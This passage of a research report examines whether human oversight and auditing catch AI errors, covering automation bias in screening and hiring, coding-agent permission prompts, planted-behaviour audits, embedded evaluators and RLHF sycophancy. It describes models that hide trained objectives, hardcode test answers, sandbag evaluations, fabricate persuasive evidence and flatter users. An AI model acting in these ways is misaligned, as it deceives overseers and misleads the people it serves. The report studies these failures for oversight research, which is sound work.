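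Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. These averages measure overall accuracy, in which a wrongful denial counts the same as any other mistake, so they aren't enough to tell whether oversight works.

### Discriminatory recommendations in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. The AI was discriminatory in some cases and programmed to be fair in others. The professionals were equally likely to follow its recommendations in both cases.

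Participants followed 55 percent of the system's recommendations, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, but rejecting the rest did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). Participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that some of them lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

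Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time, so the experiment supports fixing the model and auditing its results. It is weaker evidence about whether the same professionals would notice a plain factual mistake, such as the wrong salary on an application.

### Mammography in Sweden

Breast screening provides the most favourable evidence. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in the AI group sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader.

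Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Finding more cancers is less reassuring if other dangerous ones are missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's protocol allowed for a rate up to 20 percent higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test of being no worse. An article on ecancer announced a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence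 interval also allows for an 18 percent increase.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Nobody yet knows how AI-supported reading affects deaths, or how many of the additional cancers it finds would never have caused harm.

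The trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. It probably helped that a radiologist still read every examination and that the second reader's time went to the women most likely to have cancer. Sánchez suggests that the form of the software's output also matters. A radiologist can check a flagged region by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one. This remains a hypothesis, but a benefits office could apply it by having the model highlight the severance payment instead of drafting the denial.

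Some of MASAI's success is also due to the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist working with AI was no worse at detecting cancer than two radiologists, and neither was AI alone. MASAI had no AI-only group, so its results can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software or how often they corrected it.

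Two smaller experiments in Sánchez's review suggest that mammogram readers often don't correct the AI's errors. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. In the other experiment, ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them.

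Both experiments showed readers far more AI errors than they would meet in practice, and no patient's care depended on their answers. The experiments' results are still compatible with MASAI's. If software is right about most examinations, a radiologist who follows it closely will do well on average, even if she rarely notices its errors.

### Loss of skill after colonoscopy with AI

People can catch a system's mistakes only while they can still do the work themselves. Early evidence from colonoscopy suggests that this ability may decline. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights possible growths usually raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, the rate was 54.8 percent with AI and 40.4 percent without.

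In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI tool after its introduction. They compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

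The study was observational, and *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives several reasons for caution. The researchers did not explain in detail how they selected the patients, who differed between the two periods. They also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument. Doctors usually look for growths during withdrawal, so the time they took could have affected the result. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, though possibly by chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

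The later group of patients contained more men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference alone should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for sex and still found a decline. Differences they didn't measure could explain the decline, and three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, says in Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy. If the effect is real, it matters most when people have to take over from a failed system. A benefits office that expects its caseworkers to decide claims by hand during a breakdown should check from time to time that they still can.

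### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a programmer, can ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. The same users do reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

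In a more direct test by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

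Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with that classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with real files, and they didn't know that Anthropic was measuring their response to a dangerous command. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands. Even so, the test is more informative than an approval rate from ordinary use, because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

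Many users stop reading permission prompts or switch them off. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that three read the prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

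*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often. According to notes on jc-aiwiki, a secondary source, automatic approval is about 20 percent among new users and over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 percent.

Reports of damage show some of what goes wrong, but not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt might ask to run a script with a routine name, and a user who agrees authorises whatever code is in it.

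*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show only a raw command, which gives the user less information to judge by than a plan or a before-and-after comparison of an edited file. It also cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox, a closed area that limits the damage the agent can do, cut prompts by 84 percent. This protection depends on the sandbox being set up correctly.

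### What separates success from failure

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the likely causes together. The researchers asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made automated checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

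Participants readily noticed the defects that failed the checks, but in the first round they resolved only 10 of 36 silent ones. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers use test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct, which would leave them exposed to silent defects. A benefits draft that misclassifies severance pay can also be a silent defect.

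Rare errors are harder to catch because people relax between them. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When they completed one correct task in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results fit the decline Anthropic found over a long run of prompts. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did badly even though 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, so frequent errors don't guarantee vigilance.

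Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect. Still, an office that allows 30 seconds per draft leaves no time for careful checking.

To catch errors, people also need information or knowledge that the system lacks. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, so its mistakes could not influence their judgement. A person giving a second opinion on another person's judgement also needs to form it without seeing the first. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced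 physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

Finally, people need to learn how their past decisions turned out. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results, and the number of silent defects resolved rose to 18 of 35. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Without feedback, people can fail to notice the errors of even a very poor system. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and couldn't work out the overall error rate. A caseworker is in the same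 position if she never hears which denials were overturned on appeal.

### Legal oversight and advice-taking

The AI Act requires, among other things, that overseers have training and the power to stop the system. Few experiments set up anything like these conditions. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person just received input from an AI and then made the final decision.

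| Study | What people did | What it lacks as a test of legal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis | Mostly made a choice after AI advice | People assigned and prepared to oversee, and a separate count of errors caught |
| Joint Research Centre experiment | Chose applicants with AI recommendations | The routines and consequences of a real workplace |
| MASAI | Read mammograms in a national screening programme | A count of the software's errors that radiologists corrected |
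| Dissanayake and colleagues | Checked an agent's code before handing it over | A real project, and training on the agent's typical faults |
| Anthropic's test with planted commands | Approved or refused an agent's actions | Instructions to look for danger, and files of their own to protect |

MASAI has the setting closest to legally required oversight, because qualified staff with real authority did their ordinary work. The two coding studies measured most directly whether people catch errors, since the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. The closest test of training in Sánchez's review is a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Wrong suggestions from a language model still made their reasoning less accurate. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

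To settle the question for benefits offices, researchers would need a trial that combines the realistic setting with the known errors. They could randomly assign thirty offices to three groups. Caseworkers in the first group would decide claims without the model. Those in the second would review its drafts under ordinary conditions, with the usual backlog. Those in the third would review its drafts with the support the law describes: training on the model's known faults, enough time, a reject button that works, and regular reports on which of their decisions were wrong.

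Independent examiners would then decide a sample of the claims again without seeing the draft or the caseworker's decision. The researchers could compare the examiners' decisions with the drafts and the caseworkers' decisions to count how many bad drafts the caseworkers corrected and how many good ones they made worse, and they would count wrongful denials separately. They could also use the stored drafts to measure how the model would have done alone, without any claimant receiving an unreviewed decision.

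The trial should last at least a year, so that caseworkers have time to get used to the model. Every few months they would decide some test claims without it, to show whether they had lost any skill. If each office handled 1,000 claims a month and 1 percent of the drafts were wrong, the twenty offices using the model would receive only 200 wrong drafts a month in total. Researchers might want to plant more errors, but they should put them in invented claims, because a caseworker who missed one in a real file could leave someone without money for rent.

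## Do auditors find what is wrong?

Researchers can test auditors as they test caseworkers, by planting a fault and counting how many find it. But an auditor who finds a fault can still leave it out of the report. Most of the evidence on finding faults comes from experiments with language models, and the best evidence on reporting them comes from factories in India.

### Searching for a planted fault

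In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model that engaged in reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three teams found the objective. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that such exercises need scarce human auditors, who can't repeat the search once they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to show how often auditors succeed.

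Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, some with a weaker method and others with a stronger one.

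The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess matched. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts.

The most useful extra tool made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which can reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation. When a helper model wrote varied prompts for this tool, the agent's success rate rose to 58 percent. Without the helper, the rate stayed at about 35 percent, partly because the agent never used the tool in two-thirds of the attempts.

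White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal values, helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that sorts the model's internal values into recognisable topics, and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

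These results resemble Goyal and colleagues' finding that auditors measuring a gap between groups gain more from extra queries than from deeper access to the model. Other faults may require deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another experiment, an AI agent compared a model's internal values before and after extra training, and identified what that training was about more accurately than prompt-based methods did. An auditor of the benefits model might therefore ask for both the current version and the one before the last update.

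"Black-box" access can also include more than customers get through a chat window. The three best tools in AuditBench required control over how the model's answer began or over the chat format. A provider could therefore give auditors only its public interface, call that black-box access, and leave them unable to use the tools that worked best.

The agent did worst on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Its average success rate on these was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models most resemble future frontier systems. They say that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, so even these low rates could be optimistic. But a more capable agent might make better use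 of the same tools.

### What people still have to judge

The agent was told that a behaviour had been planted, and the researchers knew what it was. In a real audit, a person has to decide which of the ten guesses is true, if any, and whether it matters. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't indicate how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

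The agent also misread good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had summaries that described the behaviour directly. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

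The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to rely on such agents. They were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site, though OpenAI had originally offered only two. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

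The investigators were open about this, so readers can allow for it. But much like a caseworker checking a draft, they could compare an agent's summary with the records it cited, but would have had difficulty noticing a record it had left out. More time on site or more people might have helped them more than deeper access to the model.

### Auditors who depend on the firm they audit

An auditor who finds a fault has a reason to keep quiet if the audited firm decides whether to hire them again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

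The rules already had safeguards: auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid on average only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the readings.

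The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
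- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

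The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk.

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor who is paid centrally, but back-checks make the false report riskier. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business.

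### How far the Indian result carries over

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The reform would probably transfer best to audits of organisations like the benefits office. A regulator could assign the auditor and pay them from a levy on all such offices. If the auditor re-decided 200 claims, a second examiner could re-decide 40 of those. Benefits law determines the right answer to most claims, so the examiner could tell whether the auditor was accurate.

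Evaluators of frontier models rarely have such a clear answer. Two competent teams might disagree about whether a model tried to evade its safeguards or misunderstood an instruction. A regulator that paid auditors for matching a second team's conclusion might therefore reward agreement more than accuracy. Back-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether rerunning a set of tests gives the reported score.

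Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited plants. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, describes only a handful of small groups that evaluate frontier AI, most of them non-profits. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas AI developers' current arrangements with evaluators are voluntary.

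The experiment shows that licensing and rotation can fail when the audited firm still chooses and pays the auditor. It is not evidence that AI evaluators falsify reports, and a non-profit founded to study AI risk has different motives from a firm that sells cheap certificates.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, gives the main argument for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't reveal whether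 a company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of a model. Apollo was itself working to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and system access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has these terms; SecureBio is on a lower tier, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

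In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redaction of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design |
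| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models; prior approval of staff contacts |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
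| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models, so it is closer to technical assistance than to an audit. The other three evaluators could find serious faults within their assigned areas. But thezvi points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

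Critics have focused on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

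Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This could protect readers from rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that only a conversation could reveal, such as a manager's instruction to ignore an alert. The agreement reduces that control by barring OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and by letting Apollo report a refusal to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

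Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams. Gujarat's plants had a similar power under the old system, when they chose their own auditors.

### The dismissed OpenAI employees

How frankly staff speak to an evaluator also depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

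The two accounts could overlap, since an employee might break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator something useful. An outsider can't judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If so, evaluators may learn less from staff even when the contract lets them ask. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

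### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's qualifications and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, is also its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one audit contract, but a harsh report could damage a partnership worth more than the audit.

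Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. These evaluators wouldn't depend on the developer for money, but they would need donors and would still depend on the developer for access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". A common fund like the one in Gujarat could provide one if every frontier developer had to contribute and none could choose who received the money.

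A fund would leave developers in control of access. Ending that control would require a regulator to set minimum terms for access and hear disputes about them.

### Finding out how much access is enough

Researchers could repeat the AuditBench experiment with human teams. They would plant faults in some models and leave others sound, randomly assign each team a level of access, and give all teams the same time. They would count false accusations as well as missed faults. AuditBench's agent had a success rate of 35.5 percent with chat alone and 58 percent with its best tool. To distinguish reliably between those two rates, researchers would need about 75 audits at each level of access. Brundage and colleagues give $300,000 as the low end for their most basic audit, so each level would cost more than $20 million. Researchers might therefore use AI agents for most of the audits and human teams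 for a sample, to see whether access helps both in the same way.

The main argument for employee-like access is that evaluators learn from staff, internal messages and the way a company responds to warnings. Planting faults in a model can't test this, but a historical test could. A developer would choose a past incident and have several teams work from its records as they stood a month before. Some teams would get only the model and its test results, while others would also get internal messages and interviews. Researchers would then compare which teams warned of the problem and how many false alarms each raised for periods when nothing went wrong.

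The teams must not already know about the incident, so the Hugging Face breach can't be used, but others may be suitable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, described that breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI is a cheaper source of evidence. For each important finding, METR could state whether it relied on the model, internal documents or a conversation with an employee, and whether the other company's terms would have let METR discover it. The companies differ too much for a clean comparison of how many faults METR finds at each. But if its most serious findings at Anthropic came from messages or conversations that OpenAI's terms rule out, regulators would have a specific reason to require that access.

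## Does human feedback make models behave as people intend?

Tracing a fault to a model's training doesn't explain why the people who rated the model's answers didn't prevent it. The annotators for the benefits model may have approved wrong drafts because they looked right. They may have judged every draft correctly, but the model learned something else from their ratings, such as to agree with whoever is writing to it. Or the model may behave as the annotators wanted, but not as claimants would have wanted. More capable annotators would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the other two.

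### Wrong answers that annotators accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two small open models, each with about seven billion parameters, and compared how people judged answers the models gave before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests.

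| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, but accuracy barely improved. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The original model's faulty program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

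The evaluators hadn't become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was probably the cause.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which resembled the way the students usually checked programs. They also did not vary the evaluators' skill, and experts with more time might have caught more errors. But many developers collect feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it.

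*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but on one benchmark the model made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

### Annotators and newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and GPT-5-mini answered the same questions on subjects such as science, long documents and detecting deception. The majority answer of several people was right 49.9 percent of the time, and the model was right 68.9 percent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions.

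*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap on 3,957 safety-related items. Groups of three people, drawn from 416 raters, were right on 62.5 percent of them, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The researchers chose tasks that are difficult for models, so the near tie doesn't mean that people have caught up. When Sonnet was wrong, the groups were right 36.7 percent of the time. The groups did much better on detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, judging 89.7 percent of them correctly.

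Neither experiment repeated the comparison of models before and after RLHF, so they can't show whether training still makes mistakes more persuasive. They do show that ordinary raters often can't tell which of a newer model's answers are wrong. Both experiments recruited people through the online platform Prolific. A benefits lawyer reviewing benefits decisions might do considerably better than they did.

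### How a liking for agreement becomes sycophancy

Even annotators who can recognise a correct answer may prefer a pleasant one. Suppose a claimant writes to the model, "I'm fairly sure my severance counts as wages." If she is wrong, an annotator may still choose an answer that agrees with her, because it seems kinder or because the annotator has the same misconception.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such choices make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the chance that annotators prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one. The important quantity is the average log-odds over all such pairs, weighted by how likely the original model is to produce each answer:

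$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $B$ is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward, and a small amount of training to increase that reward makes the model more sycophantic. This assumes that the reward model can fit the annotators' preferences exactly.

The log-odds give extra weight to decisive judgements. Suppose there is one agreeing answer and ten equally likely correcting answers. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60 percent of the time. The tenth correction quotes the severance rule so clearly that they prefer agreement only 1 percent of the time. Then

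$$B = \frac{9\ln(0.6/0.4) + \ln(0.01/0.99)}{10} \approx -0.09$$

Training would reduce agreement here, even though annotators slightly preferred the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten. A provider could therefore benefit from including some corrections that annotators cannot dismiss.

Shapira and colleagues also measured this bias in publicly available reward models. For each question containing a false belief, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the reward models scored the endorsements higher on average. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement with the false belief became more common on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less common on the rest. Commercial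 developers' private reward models may have more or less of this bias.

A sycophantic model can also mislead the person overseeing it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed a model's answer in 4 to 11 percent of cases. A caseworker who questions a correct draft might take the changed answer as confirmation that the draft was wrong. The paper suggests RLHF as the cause, but the study had no access to the models' internals.

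Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes that severance pay counts as wages will probably give a better rating to an answer that confirms it, whereas an independent annotator might know the rule. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

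### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

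Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

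By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Users' ratings contributed to the fault, and testers warned of it. Users pressed a button to show whether they liked a single reply. The testers had studied the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, and they judged whether the model's behaviour fitted those principles. But the users' ratings went straight into the reward, while the testers could only advise. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it isn't possible to determine from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

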